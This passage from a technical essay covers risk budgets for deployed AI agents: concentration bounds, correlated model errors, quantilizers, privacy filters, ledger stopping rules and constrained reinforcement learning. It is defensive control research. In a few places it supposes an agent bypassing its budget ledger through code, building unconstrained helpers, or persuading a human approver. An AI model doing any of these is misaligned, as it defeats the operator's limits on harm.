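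Let *X*ᵢ be the harm in session *i*, which lies between 0 and *b*. Let *μ*ᵢ be the expected harm in that session, given everything that happened in the earlier ones. The difference *X*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ is then zero on average, so the sum of these differences is a martingale. Each difference lies in a range of width *b*, and the inequality gives

P( (*X*₁ − *μ*₁) + … + (*X*ₙ − *μ*ₙ) ≥ *t* ) ≤ exp(−2*t*²/(*nb*²)).

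Setting the right-hand side equal to *δ* and solving for *t* gives *t* = *b*√(*n* ln(1/*δ*)/2). If no *μ*ᵢ is ever greater than *μ*, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*

*X*₁ + … + *X*ₙ ≤ *nμ* + *b*√(*n* ln(1/*δ*)/2).

This has the same form as advanced composition, with one term that grows with the number of sessions and one that grows with its square root. But the average privacy loss in the earlier example was only a twentieth of the largest possible loss, while the average refund can be a larger fraction of the largest refund.

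Suppose the agent can refund up to $50 in a session and its expected refund is never more than $5. With *δ* = 10^−6, the bound works out as follows:

| Sessions | Expected total, at most | Allowance for fluctuation | Bound per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $500 | $1,314 | $18.14 |
| 10,000 | $50,000 | $13,141 | $6.31 |
| 1,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $131,414 | $5.13 |

On a day with 10,000 sessions, the retailer can be almost certain that refunds will stay below about $63,000, although the cap of $50 per session would allow $500,000. More sessions bring the bound per session closer to $5 but never below it, so a retailer that can afford only $20,000 a day has to reduce the expected refund. By the same formula, an expected refund of at most $1.24 per session would keep the total within $20,000 with 99% probability on any given day. This is somewhat cautious, because the inequality does not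 account for how rarely the agent pays the full $50.

The weak point is the condition that the expected harm stays below *μ* whatever happened in the earlier sessions, because a shared fault can break that condition.

### When sessions fail together

Boole's inequality holds however closely the sessions depend on one another, and so does the rule that expected costs add. The allowance for fluctuation does not. If every pair of sessions has correlation *ρ* and each session's harm has standard deviation *σ*, the standard deviation of the total is

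*σ*√(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)).

Suppose each session has a 10% chance of a $50 refund and otherwise pays nothing. The mean per session is $5 and the standard deviation is $15. Over 10,000 sessions, the expected total is $50,000 whatever the correlation *ρ* between sessions. The standard deviation of the total is $1,500 if the sessions are independent, about $15,000 if *ρ* is 0.01, and about $47,000 if *ρ* is 0.1. A correlation too weak to notice in a few hundred sessions can therefore make the daily total ten times as variable. With any fixed positive correlation, the standard deviation eventually grows in proportion to the number of sessions, so adding sessions no longer makes the total more predictable relative to its size.

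*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of three models from different companies on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. A second company's model may therefore give less protection as a backup than an operator expects.

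Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, seems at first to find the opposite. He had small models answer the same sets of questions 30 to 100 times and looked for questions that a model got right or wrong together. He detected no such pattern in twelve runs where each answer had its own random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices). The pattern appeared only when all the questions in one pass shared a seed or a set of worked examples in the prompt. For instance, one model tended to copy the answer letters from the examples. The test could have missed small clusters, since it detected a common factor affecting only nine questions in at most a quarter of simulations.

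The findings are compatible. A fixed model has a fixed chance of failing on a given input, so separate attempts with separate seeds fail independently. Different models can still tend to fail on the same inputs, which is what the other two papers measured. Even with separate seeds, copies of an agent will fail together when something changes for all of them at once, such as the prompt or the kind of request customers send.

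Uncertainty about the model has a similar effect on an operator's forecast. Suppose that, after testing, the retailer thinks there is a 90% chance that its agent never deletes an account without permission, and a 10% chance that it does so in 1 in 10,000 sessions. The average risk is then 1 in 100,000 per session, and the expected number of wrongful deletions over 3.65 million sessions a year is still about 36. But the actual number will be either zero or about 365. The chance of any wrongful deletion in the year is only 10%, whereas it would be almost certain if each session independently carried the average risk.

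The first wrongful deletion would show which kind of agent the retailer has, and the risk in every later session would then be ten times the original estimate. The martingale bound with *μ* = 1 in 100,000 is therefore invalid here. The retailer can use the bound safely only by setting *μ* to the worse rate of 1 in 10,000 or by stopping the agent after the first failure.

Errors also cluster within a single run. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) criticises treating every token as an independent chance of failure. Most slips, such as an odd synonym, don't affect the rest of the text, but after a mistake at a key token, the model continues fluently from the wrong premise. The paper bounds the chance of a disruptive error by the number of key tokens times the error rate at those tokens. In a run of 1,000 tokens with an error rate of 0.1%, the independence formula gives a 63% chance of at least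 one error. If only 20 of those tokens matter, the chance of a disruptive error is at most 2%. Most of this reduction comes from counting fewer tokens, not from the clustering. Similarly, for an agent, it is better to count the actions that can do harm than to count every step.

### Sampling from what trusted people would do

All of these calculations need a limit on the harm or risk of each session, and often nobody can list the harms in advance. A *quantilizer* gives a limit relative to someone the operator already trusts. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal, which came from Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The agent works in three steps:

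1. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the replies that experienced staff would give to a complaint, weighted by how likely they are.
2. It ranks the actions by how useful it expects them to be.
3. It picks at random from the best fraction *q*, keeping the original weights.

With *q* = 0.1, the agent samples from the best tenth of what staff might do. With *q* = 1, it simply imitates staff, and as *q* approaches zero, it comes closer to always taking the top-ranked action.

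Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property that makes this safe. If *D*(*a*) is the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer, then *Q*(*a*) is at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. For any cost *c* that is never negative, it follows that

E_Q[*c*] = Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*)/*q* = E_D[*c*]/*q*.

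So if staff cause an average of $2 of unmeasured harm per complaint, a 0.1-quantilizer causes an average of at most $20 per complaint. The retailer doesn't have to know what the harm is. An agent that maximised its estimate of usefulness would have no such limit, because it might always choose an action that staff take once in a million complaints.

The factor can be as high as 1/*q*, since the harmful actions may all rank in the top tenth. For example, an agent that ranks replies by customer satisfaction will probably give a high rank to a refund the customer isn't owed.

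Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a misleading score: a car stuck between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game. Agents that maximised the score exploited its flaws and did badly by the true measure, and quantilizers beat them on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer did much better on the hopping task, with *q* = 0.01, but somewhat worse on the other two. In practice, the agent has to learn the trusted distribution from a limited number of examples, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors in what it learns.

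The method also relies on someone resisting the temptation to lower *q*. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares *q* to a knob that seems to improve performance as you turn it, while the risk rises until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

### Drawing more than once

The 1/*q* limit applies to a single draw. MIRI mentions Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A short calculation shows how much the guarantee can weaken over repeated draws.

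Suppose an agent makes *N* choices and draws separately for each. Each draw can make its action up to 1/*q* times as likely, so a particular sequence of *N* actions can become up to (1/*q*)^*N* times as likely. With *q* = 0.1 and *N* = 3, that is a factor of 1,000.

This can happen. Suppose staff do each of three things independently on one occasion in ten: export a customer list, compress a file, and email a file to an outside address. They do all three in a row once in 1,000 times. If each action ranks in the top tenth at its step, the quantilizer does all three every time. The leak becomes 1,000 times as likely, although each action becomes only ten times as likely.

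The result is much better if the costs simply add and earlier choices do not affect later ones. If staff cause an expected cost of *c* at each step, the quantilizer's expected total over *N* steps is at most *Nc*/*q*. For three steps at $1 each with *q* = 0.1, that limit is $30, ten times the $3 that staff would cause. Refunds to unrelated customers may meet these conditions, but disclosures about one customer do not, because the harm of revealing an address depends on what the agent has already revealed.

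An operator could keep the overall factor at 10 by making each draw more cautious. But with three steps, the agent would have to draw each action from the best 46%, and with 100 steps from the best 98%, which is hardly different from imitating the staff.

Alternatively, the agent can draw only once, picking a whole *policy* (a complete rule for what to do in every situation) at random from the best fraction *q* of the policies that trusted people might follow. The formula then applies to the policy as if it were a single action, so the expected harm from everything the agent does under it is at most 1/*q* times the expected harm from a randomly drawn trusted policy over the same period. Someone has to make this draw outside the sessions and load the same policy into each. If memoryless sessions each draw their own policy, the 1/*q* factors multiply again for any harm that needs several sessions.

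Using a single draw for all sessions makes them fail together. If 1% of the trusted policies are harmful, a 0.1-quantilizer has up to a 10% chance of picking a harmful one each time it draws. With a single draw, that is the chance that every session follows a harmful policy. If each session draws separately, up to 10% of the sessions follow one almost every day. The expected number of affected sessions is the same, so the operator has to decide whether a rare disaster is worse than frequent smaller harms.

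The operator can also avoid the multiplying factors when harm depends only on the situations an agent passes through. Mathematicians model this as a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. For each state *s*, let *Z*_σ(*s*) be the share of time that trusted staff would spend in it and *Z*_π(*s*) the share that the agent spends. (Both shares give less weight to later steps.) If each state has its own unknown cost and the costs add, the agent's expected cost is at most

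max over *s* of *Z*_π(*s*)/*Z*_σ(*s*)

times that of the staff. For example, if staff spend 1% of their time overriding payment limits and the agent spends 5%, the factor is 5, provided that no other state has a higher ratio.

The agent then maximizes its reward minus a penalty proportional to this factor. Since the factor compares shares of time instead of whole sequences, it does not multiply at every step. If each step counts for a fixed proportion less than the one before, the best policy depends only on the current state, so an agent can follow it without remembering earlier steps. But the guarantee covers harmful combinations only if the state includes the relevant history, such as whether the agent has already read the payroll file.

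Quantilizers may also lose their guarantee when they build other agents. MIRI argues that a quantilizer would avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to build its helpers as quantilizers or to remain one when it improves itself. The objection is strongest where trusted people often delegate. If experienced staff regularly write scripts to do their work, the agent's decision to write one will look ordinary, whatever the script does.

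### Setting the distance from a trusted policy with data

Someone has to choose a quantilizer's *q*, and the limit is only as good as the trusted distribution. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) describe a related method that uses data to choose how far an agent may depart from a safe policy. They start with a safe policy, whose risk the operator already accepts, and a new policy trained to perform better. The method caps the new policy's probability for each action at *β* times the safe policy's probability, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Raising *β* from very small to very large moves the result from the safe policy to the new one.

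The method starts *β* at the safe end of its range and raises it as long as the estimated risk stays within the operator's tolerance *α*. It estimates this risk from records of what happened under earlier policies, giving more weight to actions that the capped policy would take more often.

Prinster and colleagues tested this on a language model that designed sequences for an artificial version of a protein-engineering problem. Without the cap, the share of unusable designs quickly rose above 80%. The cap kept that share under control, and moderate settings improved the results slightly, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

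The guarantee is that, if the mix of requests stays stable, the expected loss in each round is at most *α*, apart from a small correction. Over *N* rounds, the expected total can therefore reach *Nα*. If the retailer can accept only one expected failure in a day of 10,000 sessions, it has to set *α* to 1 in 10,000, and it needs enough records from the safe policy to estimate a risk that small.

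## Stopping before the total is exceeded

Advanced composition and the bound on refunds both require the number of sessions to be fixed before anything runs. Advanced composition also requires fixing in advance how much each session will count toward the total. But an agent usually decides after each result whether to continue and what to do next, and its users can steer those decisions based on what has already happened. Only some of the formulas still hold when sessions are chosen this way.

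### Why choosing along the way breaks the calculation

Rogers and colleagues imagine an analyst who asks a database for noisy counts, one at a time, until a count exceeds some threshold. Nobody can state the total privacy loss at the start, because the analyst might stop after ten rounds or ten thousand.

For basic composition, where the losses add, one can wait until the analyst stops and then put the actual number of rounds into the formula. This doesn't work for advanced composition, because the small probability *δ*′ that its formula allows for applies only to a number of rounds chosen without looking at the answers. An analyst who watches the loss build up can stop just when it is unusually high.

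Suppose a bound has a 5% chance of being wrong at any one moment fixed in advance, and someone checks it after 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 sessions. At each later check, 99% of the sessions are new since the previous check, so the results are nearly independent. The chance that the bound is wrong at one or more of the three checks is about 14%, and with enough such checks it is almost certain to be wrong at least once.

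The retailer could make the same mistake with refunds. The earlier bound for 100 sessions was about $1,800, with a one-in-a-million chance of error. That chance may be higher if a manager watches the refunds come in and uses them to decide when to apply the bound. Boole's inequality gives a crude correction. If the manager applies the bound after each of 10,000 sessions, the chance that it is ever wrong is at most 10,000 times one in a million, or 1%.

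### Filters and odometers

To handle such choices, Rogers and colleagues treat the analyst as an adversary. In each round *i*, the adversary sees all the earlier outputs and picks two neighbouring datasets, a pair of privacy parameters (*ε*ᵢ, *δ*ᵢ) and a program that satisfies them. The adversary then receives the program's output on one of the two datasets and tries to work out which. The total privacy loss is the sum of the losses in all rounds. Because the parameters now depend on chance, no fixed number can bound this total, so Rogers and colleagues define two tools for controlling it.

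A *privacy filter* has a budget (*ε*_g, *δ*_g) that someone fixes at the start. Before each round, it takes the parameters of all the rounds so far, including the proposed one, and returns either "continue" or "halt". It is valid if, against every adversary,

P(|total loss| > *ε*_g and the filter returns "continue") ≤ *δ*_g.

A *privacy odometer* has only the failure probability *δ*_g and no budget. It takes the parameters so far and returns a number, its reading. It is valid if, against every adversary,

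P(|total loss| > reading) ≤ *δ*_g.

The adversary may stop in any round, so an odometer's reading must be a running upper bound that holds in all rounds simultaneously.

The sum of the *ε*ᵢ is a valid odometer reading, and halting before that sum exceeds *ε*_g is a valid filter, provided that the sum of the *δ*ᵢ has its own cap. *DDUO* (Abuah, Silence and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python library that includes both tools. A programmer who counts the rows of a table twice, with *ε* = 1 each time, gets an odometer reading of 2, and can set a filter to cap the total.

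An odometer doesn't limit future privacy loss, so a reading of 2 today could become 20 next month. Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2026) note in *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* that odometers cannot guarantee a level of privacy in advance but can give guarantees after the fact. An odometer suits an analyst who needs a certain accuracy and will accept whatever privacy loss it takes. A retailer that wants to tell its customers the most it will ever reveal needs a filter.

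Räisä and colleagues show a flaw in one existing definition of after-the-fact guarantees, which allows a small chance of failure. Someone can weaken the guarantee just by transforming the published output, without using the data again. They propose a replacement definition without this flaw.

### Why an odometer has to read higher

A single formula serves both purposes when everyone fixes their parameters beforehand, but Rogers and colleagues prove that it doesn't when the adversary chooses the parameters along the way.

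Their adversary needs very little freedom. It runs randomised response with the same small *ε* in every round and chooses only when to stop. The database has *n* records, and the adversary gets up to *n* rounds with *ε* = 1/*n*. After each round *t*, it compares the total loss with the average loss for that many rounds, and stops as soon as the excess reaches

*Cε*√(*t* ln(ln *n*/*δ*)),

where *C* is a constant.

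We can see how often this happens by looking only at rounds that are far apart, with each round number a fixed multiple of the one before. There are roughly ln *n* of these rounds, and they behave almost like independent trials. With a suitable *C*, the chance of a large enough excess in each is at least about *δ*/ln *n*, so the chance of at least one such excess is about *δ*. An odometer whose allowance for fluctuation grew more slowly than this would be too low too often.

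The odometer has ln(ln *n*/*δ*) inside the square root where advanced composition has ln(1/*δ*). Leaving constants aside, this makes the odometer's allowance larger by a factor of at most √(ln ln *n*). For a million records, the allowance is 37% larger if *δ* is 5% and 9% larger if *δ* is one in a million. The gap disappears as *δ* becomes much smaller than 1/*n*, and privacy work usually uses a *δ* that small.

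A filter avoids the loss because it has to be accurate only at the budget. The analyst gains nothing by choosing when to stop below the budget. An odometer has to track the loss closely at every point, so each point is another chance for error.

Whitehouse and colleagues later built odometers with better constants. After 100 programs with *ε* = 0.1 and a *δ* of one in a million, one of them gives a bound of about 6.2 when tuned for that point. The bound would be 5.8 if the number of programs were fixed beforehand. They found no odometer that is best at every point, since one that is tight early must be looser later.

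### Filters that match the fixed-length formula

Rogers and colleagues also gave a filter based on advanced composition, but its constants were large. Whitehouse and colleagues removed most of that cost. For programs with *δ*ᵢ = 0, their filter halts before the sum over all programs, including the next, would make

√(2 ln(1/*δ*) Σ*ε*ᵢ²) + ½Σ*ε*ᵢ² > *ε*.

With a budget of *ε* = 5.76, *δ* at one in a million and programs that each use 0.1, plain addition allows 57 programs. The original advanced filter allows only 45. The new filter allows 100, the same number as advanced composition allows when everything is fixed in advance.

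The proof relies on the *optional stopping* theorem. Under certain technical conditions, a gambler in a fair or unfavourable game cannot come out ahead on average by using past results to choose when to quit. Whitehouse and colleagues turn the privacy loss into such a game and measure its length by Σ*ε*ᵢ² instead of the number of rounds, so an analyst can freely swap ten programs with *ε* = 0.1 for one with *ε* of about 0.32.

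A filter might do better still with an exact calculation, because a program's *ε* describes only its worst output, while the full distribution of its privacy loss contains more information. Computers can combine these distributions almost exactly when they are fixed in advance. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies the *natural filter*, which combines the distributions of the programs the analyst actually chose and halts when the result would exceed the budget. This filter often isn't *free*, the paper's term for a filter that guarantees the whole interaction stays within the budget.

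An example with money shows how it can fail. Suppose an agent may have at most a 10% chance of losing more than $100. Its first action costs either $60 or nothing, with equal probability. It then takes one of two further actions:

- X has a 20% chance of costing $50 and otherwise costs nothing.
- Y has a 10% chance of costing $110 and otherwise costs nothing.

If the agent plans X from the start, it has a 10% chance of losing more than $100, because this happens only when the first action costs $60 and X costs $50. If it plans Y, the chance is also 10%. Both plans stay within the limit. But an agent that takes X after losing $60, and Y after losing nothing, has a ½ × 20% + ½ × 10% = 15% chance of losing more than $100.

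When each action's use of the budget is a single number, choosing the second action after seeing the first result cannot raise the worst total. If the first action uses 3 units and the options for the second use 4 and 5, the worst total is 8 whether the agent chooses before or after the first result. Regehr and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, the natural filter is free for every budget only if the available programs can be ranked in a similar way. However many programs the analyst combines, one of any two combinations must be at least as revealing as the other in every respect. Standard programs with Gaussian noise meet this condition, but programs that satisfy ordinary differential privacy generally do not.

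When the natural filter fails under an (*ε*, *δ*) budget and the programs meet a symmetry condition, the true parameters are worse than intended by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

A *residue filter* fixes this by tracking what remains of the budget instead of what has been used. After each program, it sets a new remaining budget that, combined with what the program used, stays within the old one. In the money example, the new budget could be "at most a 10% chance of losing more than $40". This rules out X whatever the first action cost, so the agent can no longer exploit the result. With a Gaussian budget, the residue filter allows on average about 1.57 times as many small programs as the earlier Gaussian filter. In the long run, it allows as many as if the analyst had fixed everything beforehand.

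An agent's operator can avoid most of these complications by recording single numbers, such as dollar amounts or upper bounds on a probability, and adding them up.

### Charging for what happened

All of these filters count what a program could reveal against the total. Its actual output may reveal much less, so a filter that counted only actual losses might allow many more releases. *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) shows why the obvious way to do this fails.

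The obvious filter adds up the actual losses so far and halts if the next output has more than a *δ* chance of taking the total above *ε*. Suppose a program publishes someone's secret with probability *p*, which is no more than *δ*, and otherwise prints a blank. A blank reveals nothing, so the total stays at zero and the filter lets the program run again. If the rounds continue without limit, the program is certain to publish the secret eventually.

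Taylor and colleagues repair the filter by making it look further ahead. While a request is waiting, and before its output exists, the filter considers all the outputs that might result. It allows another request afterwards only if, with probability at least 1 − *θ*, the coming output will leave the next release with at most a *δ̃* chance of exceeding *ε*, whatever the next request turns out to be. The operator sets *δ̃*, *θ* and a maximum number of releases *N* in advance so that

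*δ̃* + *θ*(1 − *δ̃*)*N* ≤ *δ*.

In the example with the secret, the filter allows a long series only if *p* is at most *θ*. All *N* releases together then have at most an *Nθ* chance of publishing the secret, which is no more than *δ*.

In a simulation with noisy counts and a maximum of 48 releases, this filter generally ran longer than three filters that count the worst-case loss. It was slightly more likely than one of them to stop in the first few rounds, presumably when the noisy counts happened to reveal more than usual. The method can also require a lot of computation because it must check every pair of neighbouring databases and every request the analyst might make next.

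### A stopping rule for agents

The filter based on plain addition carries over to agents almost unchanged. Let *B* be the budget and *R* the total in the ledger, which starts at zero. Before each action, a component outside the agent does the following:

1. It sets a charge *r* for the proposed action, using only what it knows before the action runs.
2. If *R* + *r* > *B*, it blocks the action and stops the agent.
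3. Otherwise it adds *r* to the ledger and lets the action run.

**The ledger total never exceeds the budget *B*.** This follows by induction, because the total starts at zero, which is within *B*, and the component adds a charge only if the new total is also within *B*. If no action uses more of the budget than it is charged for, actual use stays within *B* too. This holds whatever actions the agent chooses, even if someone has taken control of it.

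**The chance of any failure is also at most the budget**, if each charge is a valid bound on the probability of failure. Let *r*ₖ be the charge for action *k*. Let *A*ₖ be 1 if the action runs and 0 if the component blocks it, and let *F*ₖ be 1 if the action runs and fails. Suppose that, given everything known just before action *k*, its chance of failing is at most *r*ₖ whenever it runs. The component has already settled *A*ₖ and *r*ₖ by then, so

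E[*F*ₖ] ≤ E[*A*ₖ*r*ₖ].

Adding this up over all actions gives

E[number of failures] ≤ E[*A*₁*r*₁ + *A*₂*r*₂ + …] ≤ *B*,

because the sum in the middle is the final ledger, which never exceeds *B*. As with Boole's inequality, the chance of any failure is no greater than the expected number of failures, and so at most *B*.

The proof does not require the actions to be independent, their number to be fixed in advance, or their charges to be equal. It also provides the stopping rule that Barrington's shared risk budget needed for an agent that learns from its results. In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for expected harm.

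Rogers and colleagues use a related argument for the *δ*ᵢ in a privacy filter. The argument counts only the first failure, so it needs only the weaker condition that each charge is valid while nothing has gone wrong yet. The earlier agent has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that affects 1 in 10,000 sessions, so its average risk is 1 in 100,000 per session. That average is a valid charge until the first wrongful deletion, because each clean session makes the fault slightly less likely. After 1,000 sessions, the chance of any wrongful deletion is about 0.95%, within a 1% budget. After the first wrongful deletion the charges would be too low, but the failure that the limit was meant to prevent would already have happened.

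### The rule applied to the customer-service agent

Suppose the retailer will accept a 1% chance of any unauthorised irreversible action, and each session carries a charge of 1 in 100,000. The budget lasts for

0.01 ÷ 0.00001 = 1,000 sessions.

At 10,000 sessions a day, the agent must stop in under two and a half hours. The rule is only slightly conservative here, since the exact chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent sessions is 0.995%.

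The two safeguards suggested earlier make the budget last longer by reducing the charges. If only the 200 sessions a day that need the deletion tool have it, only those sessions are charged, and the budget lasts five days. Adding the human approver lowers the charge to 1 in 100 million, provided that the approver's error rate stays at 1 in 1,000 even after the agent has argued as persuasively as it can. The budget then lasts for a million deletion sessions, or nearly 14 years.

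The retailer cannot cancel a risk charge just because a session ended well. If it did, the ledger would return to zero after every clean session, and the agent would continue until it deleted something. The filter that charged nothing for a blank had the same flaw.

The cost of refunds, by contrast, is known exactly afterwards, so the component can reserve $50 before a session and return $38 to the ledger if the agent pays out only $12. The ledger always covers what the agent has paid and might still pay, so the proof for true costs still holds.

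### Charges that are too late or too low

Some systems charge an action to the budget only after it has happened. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) describes a service that allocates calls to language models under a spending limit. It allows a call whenever any budget remains, and stops only after a call reaches or exceeds the limit. If the limit is $10 and a call made with one cent left costs 30 cents, the total is $10.29. This does little harm when every call is cheap, but an agent that could refund $5,000 with one dollar left would exceed its limit by $4,999. Charging afterwards gives no protection against a harm that one action can complete, such as deleting a database.

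Charges can also be too low. Zhang and colleagues simulated agents that each took 20 actions, with a ledger that charged for every action the agent performed without a check. The charge was the estimated probability of failure times the estimated seriousness. The true expected harm was greater than the charge on 54% of these actions. Actual harm exceeded the budget by 10% when the budget was 0.04 and by 2% when it was 0.08. (On their scale, an action that fails with the worst possible consequences counts as 1.)

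The failure probabilities were calibrated to be right on average, but the proof needs upper bounds. An estimate that is right on average will be too low for many individual actions. Selection may have made this worse, since the system skipped checks mainly on actions that looked safe, and some looked safe only because their estimates were too low. The retailer faces a similar problem if fraudsters choose when to contact its agent. A rate measured on ordinary customers is not a valid amount to count against the total for a session that a fraudster has prepared.

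The ledger had a more surprising fault in the same simulation. With the same amount of computing for checks, adding it *raised* the share of runs with a serious harmful action from 7.0% to 11.8%. When the ledger was full, the system sent later actions for checking even if they were nearly harmless, which left less computing for dangerous actions elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each kind of check works, so the size of the effect could be quite different in practice. Still, a budget only caps the total. It doesn't tell an agent which risks are worth taking, and an agent that ignores how much budget remains may waste it early. (Training can teach an agent to take the remaining budget into account.)

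The agent must also be unable to alter or bypass the component that decides how much each action counts toward the total. Abuah and colleagues designed their library for honest programmers who make mistakes, and they warn that a malicious programmer could use features of Python to bypass it and read the data directly. An agent that can write and run code in the same program as its ledger could bypass the ledger in a similar way.

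### Running without end on a finite budget

With a constant charge, every finite budget eventually runs out. The retailer could renew its 1% budget each year, but over 50 years this would allow up to a 39% chance of a failure. To keep the chance within 1% forever, the charges have to shrink fast enough for their infinite sum to stay finite. One such schedule gives action *k* a charge of at most

*r*ₖ = *B*/(*k*(*k* + 1)).

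Since 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), the first *n* charges add up to *B*(1 − 1/(*n* + 1)), which is always less than *B*. The agent therefore never runs out of budget, but its actions must keep getting safer. An agent whose risk stays at 1 in 100,000 can use this schedule for only 31 sessions before its allowance becomes too small.

An agent can usually become safer only by refusing more. Suppose a classifier screens requests to delete accounts by giving each one a score. The scores of authorised and unauthorised requests follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are three standard deviations apart, which is a fairly good classifier. The charge is the chance that it approves a request if that request is unauthorised. With a total budget of 1%, the schedule gives:

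| Request number | Largest charge allowed | Authorised requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 200 | 66% |
| 10 | 1 in 11,000 | 23% |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.45% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.04% |

The retailer receives 200 account-deletion requests a day. Even if every request were authorised, the classifier would only ever approve about 50 in total. If the retailer instead spread the 1% evenly over one year's 73,000 requests, the classifier would approve about 1,200, and the agent would then have to stop deleting accounts.

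Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, proves that this is a general problem. The paper considers an AI system that keeps proposing changes to itself and a classifier that approves or rejects each one. Let *δ*ₙ be the chance of approving the *n*th change if it is unsafe. When the features of safe and unsafe changes overlap as the paper assumes, the chance of approving the *n*th change if it is safe is at most *Cδ*ₙ^*β* for some constant *C* and an exponent *β* below 1. If *δ*ₙ falls at least as fast as 1/*n*^*p* for some *p* greater than 1, *β* can be close enough to 1 that the chances of approving safe changes also have a finite sum. The expected number of improvements is then finite, however long the system runs.

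Slower schedules that also have a finite sum, such as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), might let the best classifier approve safe changes without end, though the number approved would grow very slowly. Scrivens calculates that, over a million changes, with *δ*ₙ adding up to 1 and bell curves one standard deviation apart, no schedule lets a classifier approve more than about 87 safe changes.

The result does not apply to a gate that approves a change only when it can prove the change safe. Such a gate cannot approve an unsafe change, so it adds nothing to the total and doesn't have to become stricter over time. In the same comparison, it could approve about 500,000 changes. Scrivens tested such a gate on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and it approved 35% of the safe changes. In that test, the guarantee relied on estimates of how sensitive the model was to changes.

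Few of a retailer's decisions allow a mathematical proof, but the retailer can redesign some actions so that they use little or none of the budget. If a deleted account stays recoverable for 30 days, the deletion becomes irreversible only after that, so it uses the budget only to the extent that a wrongful deletion might go unnoticed for the whole period.

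## Training an agent to keep within a total

A stopping rule blocks an agent from outside, regardless of its plans. An agent that ignores its budget may spend it all on easy refunds in the morning and have nothing left for a serious complaint in the afternoon. *Safe reinforcement learning* methods aim to train the agent to plan within its budget, so that the rule rarely has to block it.

### The constrained Markov decision process

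In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step *t*, it observes the state *s*ₜ, takes an action *a*ₜ and receives a reward. Training adjusts its policy so that it collects more reward. A *constrained Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process with two additions: a cost *c*(*s*, *a*), kept separate from the reward, and a limit *d*. The agent must maximise its expected reward while keeping

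E[ *c*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + *γc*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *γ*²*c*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … ] ≤ *d*.

The sum runs over one episode, and the discount factor *γ*, usually just below 1, makes later costs count for less. For the retailer's agent, the state might be the conversation so far, the reward might be for resolving a complaint, and the cost might be the dollars refunded.

The cost can also represent a risk. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) sets it to 1 when the agent breaks a safety requirement, which ends the episode. The left-hand side is then the probability of failure, discounted over time, so *d* = 0.01 allows a failure in roughly one episode in 100.

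A common way to train under this constraint is the *Lagrangian* or *primal-dual* method. The agent maximises its reward minus *λ* times its cost. The algorithm raises *λ* while the average cost is above *d* and lowers it while the average is below. Impact penalties also subtract a weighted term from the reward, but the designer has to choose the weight.

### What the usual constraint allows

The constraint limits an average, so with *d* = 1 an agent may cause 100 units of damage in one episode out of 100 and none in the rest. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small game. Going left earns one point and causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the game. If the expected damage may be at most 5, the best policy that ignores past damage goes left with probability 5/6 on every turn. The damage then averages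 5, but it exceeds 5 in a third of games and 20 in about one game in 46. An agent with a hard limit of 5 goes left five times and then right, so it scores the same on average and never exceeds the limit.

The constraint also applies to each episode separately, so the expected total over *N* episodes can reach *Nd*, as with any per-episode cap on expected cost.

Discounting gives late harms little weight. With *γ* = 0.99, a harm at step 500 counts for only 0.66% of the same harm at the start. Suppose that each harmful action costs 1 and the limit *d* is 1. An agent could do no harm for 460 steps and then do harm at every step forever without exceeding the limit, because the discounted total would be only 0.98. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, likewise note that a bound on discounted cost need not enforce the corresponding bound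 on the long-run average. When episodes have a fixed end, the designer can avoid this problem by not discounting costs.

Finally, many guarantees about training let episodes below the limit offset episodes above it. Suppose the limit is 10, and the total is 20 in each of 500 training episodes and 0 in each of another 500. The average is exactly 10, so a measure that adds up the differences from the limit shows no violation. If we add up only the overruns, the violation is 5,000. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call this offsetting "error cancellations" and object that it makes the learning process unsafe. How much it matters depends on the harm. A retailer with a cap on total refunds can offset a day of high refunds with a day of low ones. But if each episode is a drive with a different passenger, the safe drives don't protect the passengers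 on the dangerous ones.

### Which constraints survive repetition

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write the constraint. The table shows the main types, without discounting. "Almost surely" means with probability one.

| Constraint | What it requires in one episode | What *N* episodes allow | Survives repetition? |
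|---|---|---|---|
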